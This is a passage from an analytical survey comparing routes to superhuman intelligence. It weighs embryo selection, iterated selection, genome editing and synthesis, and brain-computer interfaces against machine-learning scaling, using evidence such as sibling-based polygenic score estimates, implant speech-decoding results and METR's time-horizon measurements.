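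Some of the gain from selection is lost during IVF, since the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, modelled these losses using data from two groups of IVF patients. Without the losses, selecting from ten embryos with the best predictor of 2016 would have gained about 3 IQ points. With them, the expected gains for the two groups were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

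### Predicting differences between siblings

A predictor can do well in the general population and still be poor at ranking embryos. If children of wealthy parents do better on tests partly because of how they grow up, variants that happen to be common in wealthy families will count in favour of high intelligence. The score will then predict test results among unrelated people, but it won't help a couple choose among their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home.

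In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) compared how well polygenic scores predict traits among 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins in Britain and among 6,972 unrelated people. For cognitive and educational traits, differences within families accounted for only about half of the scores' predictive power, and the families' socioeconomic status explained most of the rest. For height, nearly all the predictive power remained within families.

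Lin and colleagues estimate that the best polygenic scores explain 11% of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people, a correlation of 0.33. If the correlation is half that within families, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain a little under 3 IQ points. This is no higher than the 2019 estimate, which assumed that scores predict as well within families as between them.

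Companies claim much more. Nucleus Genomics, a US start-up, announced a new model in September 2026 and said that it could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The model ranks embryos without changing their DNA, and 14 points is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten. Compared with having an average embryo, the expected gain from choosing the best is about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

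The company says its score explains 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Its figures are at least consistent with each other, because a correlation of √0.19, or 0.44, gives 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.44, about 7 points. But the 19% is corrected for the unreliability of the test, a measure of verbal and numerical reasoning from the UK Biobank, a large health study. People's results on a short test vary from day to day, which hides part of the link between genes and ability, so the correction estimates what a perfect test would have shown. If the test's reliability is 0.6, for example, the company's score explains only about 11% of the variance in people's actual results. The correction is reasonable for predicting ability, but it makes the company's figure look better next to academic figures that lack it.

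Critics have argued that the ceiling is not far above this. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay that predates the new company scores, cites a large sibling study in which the common variants that these scores use could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. That would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to 6 points. The essay notes that a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Gwern's ceiling was higher, at 9 points, because he started from a figure of 33% for the variance that common variants explain among unrelated people.

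| Estimate | Predictor | Gain from ten embryos (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | perfect | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | ceiling, from unrelated people | 9 |
| Nucleus, as reported by Freedom Bunker | its 2026 score, corrected for test reliability | 7 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | ceiling, from siblings | 6 |
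| Karavani and colleagues | 2019 score | 3 |

Nucleus's claim is above the ceiling estimated from siblings, but the two figures are probably on different scales. If the 14% comes from uncorrected test results, as such figures usually do, the company's score falls below the ceiling. It would still capture most of what a predictor could, a large improvement over the published predictors.

Independent bodies are unconvinced. A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its IVF service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The finding does not rule out a real average gain. A predictor can raise the average by several points even if it usually misses the best of ten, as happened with height. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo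 screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use.

*These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus that also screens embryos for IQ. Nobody can yet compare any of the predictions with how selected embryos turn out as adults, because the first baby from polygenic selection was born in mid-2020, according to Gwern.

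### Routes to larger gains

Even if the 7-point gain is real, it would change the world's supply of scientists very little. Raising a group's average IQ by 7 points makes IQs above 145 about four times as common in that group. According to Gwern, about 1% of American parents used IVF in 2016. If all of them had selected for intelligence, the number of American children with IQs above 145 would have risen by about 3%.

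Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years. They saw much more potential in combining it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which can develop into many other cell types.

The simplest use of such cells would be to make hundreds of eggs for one couple. If Nucleus's score is as good as the company says, choosing the best of 500 embryos would gain about 14 points. Laboratories would have to test every embryo, so the cost would rise in proportion to the number of embryos, while each extra embryo would add less to the gain.

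#### Iterated embryo selection

A bigger gain would come from breeding several generations in the laboratory, an idea that EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* traces to Carl Shulman in 2009. Technicians would:

1. read the DNA of many embryos and keep those with the highest scores;
2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which would mature within six months;
3. cross these to make new embryos;
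4. repeat the cycle, and transfer an embryo to a womb only at the end.

With ten embryos from each cross and a correlation of 0.3, a round adds about 3.5 IQ points. A dozen rounds would add around 40 if every round worked as well as the first. Later rounds would add less, because selection reduces the variation among the embryos and the markers in the score become less correlated with the variants that affect intelligence. A better predictor, or more embryos per round, would raise the total.

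The child would have little genetic resemblance to any one couple. Shulman and Bostrom noted that the method needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, or else must use some of its selective power to remove harmful genes. Gwern guessed that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

Iterated selection still lacks a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In Gwern's account, which mostly uses evidence from 2016 to 2020, laboratories had made steady progress in rats and mice and some in human cells, and researchers spoke of helping infertile couples within five or ten years. Fertility treatment needs the process to work only once, but iterated selection needs it to work a dozen times in a row without the cells accumulating damage. Gwern thought that this would certainly not happen within a decade and that no measured trend could be used to predict when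 it would. Companies selling embryo selection in 2026 are still limited by the shortage of eggs. Nucleus scores whatever embryos an ordinary IVF cycle produces, and SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes the small number of embryos per cycle as a key bottleneck.

#### Editing and synthesis

Genome editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, with tools such as CRISPR. Gwern argues against it mostly on the grounds that the expected gain is small. He estimates that a laboratory could safely make perhaps five different edits to an embryo, each worth about 0.2 IQ points. As few as 10% of the edits might have any effect, because many of the variants in a polygenic score don't affect intelligence themselves and only lie near variants that do. At that rate, the expected gain is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1 points. Knowing which variants to edit would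 raise it to 1 point.

The limit on edits may not last. In 2019, researchers raised the number of edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600, a jump that Gwern says nobody had forecast. But these were repeats of the same kind of edit, and it was unclear whether the method would ever work for thousands of different ones. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has an interest in saying so, but Gwern agrees with him.

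Genome synthesis would avoid the limit by building the DNA from scratch. Chemists routinely make short stretches of DNA to order, and researchers have built whole yeast genomes. In principle, a designer could choose the version estimated to be best at every site where genomes vary, including versions that no donor carries. Gwern put the cost of synthesizing a human genome at about $1 billion and, by extrapolating the fall in prices, expected it to drop to $10–30 million around 2035.

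In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern used iterated selection and DNA synthesis to illustrate the difference between technologies that have one way to succeed and those that have many. Iterated selection requires close control over turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. He thought there was probably only one effective procedure for that, and the whole cycle fails if it can't be made to work. Synthesis has many competing ways to join the units of DNA, so when one stalls, the others can keep lowering the price. He bet on synthesis, even though iterated selection had a considerable head start.

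The contrast is right about making DNA but weaker about making people. Whichever synthesis method is used, someone must still put a complete human genome into a cell, add the chemical marks that control which genes the cell uses, and obtain a healthy embryo. Gwern mentions the marks and says that yeast may have been simple enough to do without them. He judged the obstacles to iterated selection to be greater still. But every synthesis method depends on these last steps, so failure there would stop them all, and the falling price of DNA doesn't indicate when anyone will solve them.

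Synthesis also shares a problem with editing. If a designer sets only the markers in a polygenic score to their best versions, most of the changes may do nothing. To avoid this, the designer would have to copy the long stretches of DNA around the markers from real people, or first find out which variants cause the effects.

Cloning would not require a genetic predictor of intelligence. Gwern estimated that cloning the most capable person available could produce a child three or four standard deviations above average. But the child could never exceed the donor, and cloning is illegal in many countries, so he expected nobody to use it at scale.

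### How far the predictions can be trusted

Polygenic scores work best for people who resemble the participants in the original studies. The Live Science opinion article *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* objects that they work poorly for people whose ancestry is not European. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry. One cause of the gap is that markers usually inherited with the variants that affect a trait in one population may not be inherited with them in another. Larger studies of other populations should narrow the gap.

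The predictor's poor portability across populations is a weak objection to this route to advanced intelligence, because a few thousand exceptional scientists could matter a great deal even if the predictor worked in only one population. It is a more serious problem for iterated selection, because mixing donors of different ancestries would supply more variation but make the predictor less accurate.

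Selection might also bring unwanted changes in other traits, since many genes affect more than one trait. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* raises this concern and adds that a score fitted to today's adults may be inaccurate for children who grow up in a different environment. Gwern replies that desirable traits are mostly genetically correlated with each other, as are diseases, and that parents can select on a weighted sum of many traits, as animal breeders usually do, instead of on intelligence alone.

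That reply is convincing for known trade-offs but less so for unknown ones, and some findings suggest that researchers don't yet understand these scores well. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* discusses a UK Biobank analysis that separated the direct effect of a child's own genes on cognitive ability from effects associated with genes that the parents carry but did not pass on. The correlation between the two was −0.59. Taken literally, this means that variants that directly raise a child's cognitive ability tend to be associated with lower ability when the parents carry them but don't pass them on. The essay presents this as doubtful and suggests that a hidden bias may explain the result, but the same bias could distort the scores that companies use to rank embryos.

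The largest uncertainty is about very large gains. A polygenic score adds up small effects that researchers estimated in people of ordinary ability. The sum is probably reliable enough for a gain of 7 points, since siblings often differ by more. Iterated selection and synthesis would combine more favourable variants than any person has ever had. The sum might predict an IQ of 300, but nobody knows whether a brain could perform that well, and IQ has no clear meaning at that level because tests rank people against each other. Gwern himself calls the effects of moving many standard deviations unclear.

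Less extreme goals depend less on the sum being accurate. John von Neumann existed, so a method that produced thousands of people as able as he was would stay within the known range of human ability.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

Every method in this section produces a child who must grow up before doing research. If parents choose an embryo in late 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and will probably begin serious research at 20 to 25, between 2047 and 2052. More money can speed up the laboratory work but can't shorten childhood by much.

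Stronger methods would start later. Suppose that iterated selection became possible in 2035 and took a dozen rounds of six months each. The first children would be born around 2042 and would begin research in the 2060s. Because the procedure would be so new, governments might insist on watching a first generation grow up before allowing a second, which would delay large numbers of enhanced scientists by another two decades.

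Bostrom accepted in *Superintelligence* that biological enhancement could produce at least a weak form of superintelligence, but he did not expect it to keep up with machines. In his article for The Conversation, he argued that machines' ultimate capacity to process information far exceeds that of any biological brain, however enhanced, and that smarter people would mainly bring machine superintelligence closer.

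Enhanced researchers can contribute only if advanced AI does not arrive first. The 2026 memo on emulation predicts AGI within five to ten years, when a child selected today would be nine at most. The first selected children might contribute a few years of work on the timeline in the older survey that Bostrom cited, which gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. If machine learning stalled for half a century, enhanced researchers could find a way forward in AI or emulation.

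## Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces work in adults, so this route would avoid the long wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up. So far, surgeons have mostly implanted them to restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Achieving greater-than-human intelligence would be harder, because an implant would have to make a healthy person think much better than they could with an ordinary computer.

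### Reading signals and writing them

Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, picks up spikes from the few neurons closest to it. Software called a decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which intentions. To train it, researchers ask a paralysed person to try to say a given sentence, or to imagine moving a hand towards a target, so that they know what the person intended when each pattern occurred.

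*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) describes one such system. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex of a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which English speech sound he is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, so some of the accuracy comes from patterns of English encoded in the model rather than from the electrodes. Another decoder turns imagined hand movements into cursor movements.

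The recorded signals drift over time, so a decoder that works today may fail next week. Neuralink, a brain-implant company, tried to solve this by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. According to CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), some participants now need ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

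Writing to the brain is much cruder than reading from it. Electrodes can pass current into tissue, which is how cochlear implants give deaf people some hearing and how deep brain stimulation relieves Parkinson's disease. But a pulse of current affects many nearby neurons, including some with unrelated functions. Neuralink plans an implant to restore sight, but its *Clinical Trials* still lists the trial as upcoming. Writing a fact or an idea would be harder still, because nobody knows which pattern of spikes would represent it in a particular brain.

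### Results in people

The participant in Card and colleagues' study used his brain-computer interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He kept a full-time job and communicated at an average of 56 words a minute. The decoder got 53% of his 183,060 sentences exactly right. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct.

The paper also reports word accuracy above 99%, but that figure comes from tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen, and he spoke more slowly in the most accurate tests. He was most accurate when he tried to speak aloud, but he later switched to moving his face without making a sound, which was faster and which he found less tiring.

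The table compares these tests with two other results. The review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* describes an earlier trial with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The Neuralink result is the company's own and comes from one participant's first week, as reported in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The electrode count for Neuralink's implant comes from the VR & AR Wiki.

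| Speech decoder | People | Electrodes | Words a minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier surface implant | 1 | 128 | 15 | 25.6% |
| Card and colleagues, speaking aloud | 1 | 256 | 31 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, speaking silently | 1 | 256 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink | 1 | 1,024 | 75 | 5.8% |

For comparison, people type about 36 words a minute on a phone and converse at about 160, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The same review gives two older speech records of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. The top speed has hardly changed since then, and the progress has been in accuracy and daily home use.

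Implants that let people type are slower. Two participants in BrainGate, an academic trial, reached up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute from participants who imagined moving individual fingers.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. A common formula is

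B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) / t,

where N is the number of targets on the screen and C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong selections in t seconds. In 2017, the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32, up from 10.39. On a grid of 900 squares, for example, that would mean picking slightly more than one correct square per second. Card and colleagues' participant reached 2.90, but CHIP warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so the gap between the two systems may be smaller than it looks.

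Neuralink claims that its record beats most able-bodied people. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) collects the company's own figures, which put the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. The claim compares one practised user's best result with other people's average. Still, it suggests that an implant can now move a cursor about as well as a hand can, which is remarkable for someone who is paralysed but would give a healthy person very little.

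The highest reported information rate for a brain-computer interface comes from an experiment on sheep. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, played tones to the sheep and used its implant to work out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second, compared with about 40 for transcribed human speech. The company also says this is 100 to 200 times the rate reported for Synchron, whose device sits inside a blood vessel and so avoids open brain surgery. That would put Synchron at one or two bits per second, though the comparison comes from a competitor. The sheep experiment shows that electrodes can pick up a lot of information about a sound, but not that any animal or person could deliberately send information that fast.

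### The number of neurons recorded at once

The longest data series in this field counts how many neurons researchers can record at once. *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, 2011) collected published experiments going back to the 1950s and found that this number had doubled about every seven years.

By Schons's rough figures, electrodes could record perhaps five cells at once in the 1980s and can now usually record up to 1,000. That is a 200-fold increase in about forty years, or a doubling about every five years. Microscopes can film a million neurons, but that is a poor guide to what an implant in a person could do soon, because the neurons must be genetically modified and the microscope needs a clear view of the tissue.

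Going from recording 1,000 neurons to recording all 86 billion in a human brain would take about 26 doublings, or around 185 years at the older rate and 130 at the newer one. A complete recording is an identifiable goal for brain emulation, where recording is one of the bottlenecks, but there is no known number of recorded neurons at which an interface would raise intelligence. An interface might need far fewer than all of them, or it might read every neuron and leave the person no cleverer, since reading a brain doesn't change what it can do.

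Performance also depends on much more than the number of neurons recorded. According to Popular Science, Musk claimed record-breaking cursor control from Neuralink's first participant when only 10–15% of the implant's electrodes were working. Neuralink credits its newest record to better software. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang et al., 2026) cut the error rate of decoders that use a single trained system to turn brain signals into text, from 24.69% to 10.22%. It did this by training on larger and more varied recordings and adding an audio language model.

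Words per minute measures something useful, but extrapolating it has a natural end point at the speed of ordinary speech. A perfect speech decoder would let a paralysed person talk as fast as everyone else.

### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom's argument against interfaces as a route to superintelligence, which *SRG 4* summarises, starts with the risks of surgery. In *Superintelligence*, he listed infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline, and cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone with a severe disability might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return.

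The evidence on safety is still limited. Neuralink, which had 21 participants in January 2026, says it has seen no serious adverse events caused by its device. Even if that is right, zero events among 21 people is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. The electrode threads also pulled back from the first participant's brain, though Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 people.

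The rest of Bostrom's argument would apply even if surgery became safer. He pointed out that the human retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain is specialised to interpret them. A healthy person can already search the Internet with eyes and fingers. Receiving more data would not make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it were upgraded too, and those parts make up almost all of the brain. An implant that took over their work would amount to a human-level AI, which could just as well run on a computer outside the skull.

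The weakest part of this is that it mostly concerns input. People take in information much faster than they can give it out, and a keyboard or a voice is a narrow channel. A faster output channel would help, but how much depends on how much time people spend waiting for it. If a fraction p of a task is communication and an interface makes that part s times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

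1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a scientist spends a tenth of her working day typing and talking to computers, and most of the day working out what to type. Even an infinitely fast interface would make her only about 11% more productive.

Memory is a better case for implants. Looking up a fact is different from knowing it, because people often make discoveries by noticing that two things they know are connected, and they can't search for a connection they haven't thought of. An implant that gave someone effortless recall of a whole scientific literature might therefore help them notice connections in a way that a screen can't. But it would have to write to memory in a form the rest of the brain could use, and current brain stimulation is far from being able to do that.

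### Extra brain modules and linked brains

One reply to Bostrom is that an interface could add new parts to the brain instead of just moving data in and out. Brains adapt to new equipment. Neuralink says its participants first control a cursor by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and just move the cursor. Perhaps a brain could learn to use an artificial module for geometry or planning in the same way.

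The cursor is a simple case, because the user can see at once whether it went to the right place and adjust. A reasoning module would have to send its results back through electrodes that stimulate neurons coarsely, in a form the brain could interpret. Someone would also have to build a module that reasons well. If it runs on a computer, building it is an AI problem, and Bostrom's point about the metal casing applies again.

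A module made of living tissue would avoid this objection. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) considers adding brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. This would be a different route from machine learning, though it is closer to biological enhancement than to an electronic interface. Kitamura assumes that the extra capacity could grow without limit, and offers no experiment in which added tissue made anyone more intelligent.

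Another proposal is to connect brains directly, so that one person could pass a thought to another without putting it into words. Bostrom considered this infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Machine learning has weakened that objection a little, since decoders already learn each person's patterns, and Neuralink hopes to pool data from many participants. But these decoders learn from examples in which researchers know the intended word or movement, and there is no comparable label for a half-formed idea in physics.

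A brain-to-brain link that translated each thought into words would work like a fast telephone. Even a better link would leave both people thinking at their normal speed. It would mainly help groups coordinate, so success would count as progress on Bostrom's route of networks and organisations.

### Coupling people to AI

The most popular reply in the AI industry is that people could keep up with machines by connecting to them. Neuralink built a small example in October 2026, when its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant who could no longer speak. Their prototype lets him think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, then takes over his computer and does the task. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that Neuralink presents this as a first illustration of what a faster link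 between brain and machine would allow.

Brain-computer interfaces are a separate route only if a person with an implant and an AI does much better than the AI alone, and much better than the same person using the AI with a keyboard. Neuralink's prototype fails the second test for anyone who can talk, because the implant transmits one sentence and Grok does the rest. This makes the participant much more independent, but it would save a healthy person only a few seconds.

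Faster implants wouldn't necessarily change this. The speed of giving an instruction matters less as AI can do more with each one. For example, if an AI works for five hours on a thirty-second spoken instruction, an instant link would save only thirty seconds.

People also have to check the work, and here a closer connection might matter more. Kitamura models a version of this problem in which the machine's processing capacity can grow without limit, but the person's own brain must do any thinking that makes their consent genuine. The brain's capacity limits the flow of information the person can handle, and therefore how much they can meaningfully agree to, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura concludes that an interface alone can't keep up with advanced AI. The cap is assumed rather than measured, but it matches ordinary experience. Someone checking a long proof is usually held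 up by understanding it, so getting the pages into their head faster would not help much.

The case for brain-computer interfaces as a separate route is strongest while people can still do some things that AI can't. Chess went through such a period, when a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best human players and the best programs. This is evidence for combining people with computers, but those teams used keyboards and screens, so it isn't evidence for implants. An implant would add something if it could pick up a judgement that the person can't easily express, such as a sense that a line of research looks wrong, and pass it to the AI in time to be useful. Even then, most further gains in the pair's ability would come from improving the AI. Coupling people to AI is therefore better treated as an addition to machine learning than as another way to reach superintelligence.

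## Machine learning at larger scale

Emulation or biological enhancement could come first only if machine learning stalled for around two decades. Whether it stalls depends largely on whether AI companies already have the methods they need.

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic" AI for systems that would replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Engineers would build them with known learning algorithms, more computing power ("compute"), more data and a lot of ordinary engineering. Christiano put the chance of this happening above 10%. He pointed out that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. His hypothesis is about the method, so the result could be one agent or many cooperating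 systems.

It isn't always clear what counts as a new idea. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, a year after Christiano wrote. One could call it a breakthrough, or just a network that trains efficiently on large amounts of text. The hypothesis is much easier to believe if it allows for new ideas as big as the transformer.

### How models improve with scale and practice

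Training starts with a network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. As developers spend more compute, C, the network's average error L falls along a fairly regular curve,

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α),

where E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the avoidable error. A company can therefore estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying for it. The curve doesn't tell the company which skills the model will have.

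Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. A model can practise tasks with hundreds of steps this way, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check solutions. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

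So known methods will be enough only if skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work, or if developers find ways to score that other work. Even if these methods are not enough on their own, they might produce AI that can automate most AI research, and that AI might find whatever idea was missing. A critic who thinks current methods lack something essential can therefore still expect them to lead to transformative AI soon.

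### The claim that something is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by Alliancy in September 2026, he called large language models (LLMs) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. LeCun has long argued that AI needs a world model, an internal model of its surroundings that lets it predict the effects of its actions. Another critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, disputed some people's claims that AGI had arrived when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported.

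Continual learning is another candidate for the missing ingredient. Developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before releasing it. The model can write notes and reread them, but it doesn't get better at a job over the months as a new employee does. The brain models with fixed synapses have a similar limitation.

These objections are easiest to assess when they predict that models will fail a particular test. Two recent tests looked like barriers. One, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player must discover by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. The foundation later reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

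Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the fairest basis for comparing companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Because the gap came from software around the model, it suggests that engineering can supply some of what looks like a missing ability, at least over the length of a game. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

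The other test, FrontierMath Tier 4, contains research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, on a corrected set of 43 problems that the research group Epoch AI had published in June. The launch score may have been too low, because 42% of all FrontierMath problems had errors. But even if a similar share of Tier 4 was faulty and the best model of 2025 had solved all the faulty problems correctly, it would have scored under 50%.

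Both cases are evidence against treating a low score today as proof of a lasting barrier. They are weaker evidence about work in general, because each test has a definite goal that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning is best suited to such goals.

### METR's time horizons

The most influential measure of progress on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then fits a curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

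P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

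The first five rows below come from a table METR (2026) published in January. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's later data file.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
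| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–61 hours |

In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates. The later file puts Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours, so the correction makes little difference overall.

#### The choice of window

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's January table gives a different doubling time for each starting year. The next table shows what each rate would imply if it continued from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, counting a month's work as 167 hours and a year's as 2,000.

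| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | early 2028 | early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | early 2027 | late 2027 |

The argument for the shortest window is that reinforcement learning on long tasks is a fairly new method, so older models are weak evidence of its pace. But the method may have boosted growth only temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A company that already spends half its compute budget on reinforcement learning cannot raise that spending tenfold in a year, as it could when the share was 1%.

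Part of the recent speed may also come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily at most other lengths. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at about 6 minutes, so the series since 2024 starts within this easier range, and its doubling time probably understates how long later doublings will take.

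The human times are a smaller problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less secure, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

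#### Horizons above 16 hours

In May 2026, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, and the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already has this problem, with an interval from 5 to 61 hours.

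METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

### Reliability in real research

A 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody checks. At 80%, Opus 4.6's horizon shrinks from 12 hours to 70 minutes, according to Metavert. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4, though the uncertainty is large and METR finds the two trends very similar over the longer run.

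Repeated attempts help less than one might hope, because they can help only on tasks that a model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. When METR gave GPT-5 repeated attempts at tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

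| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

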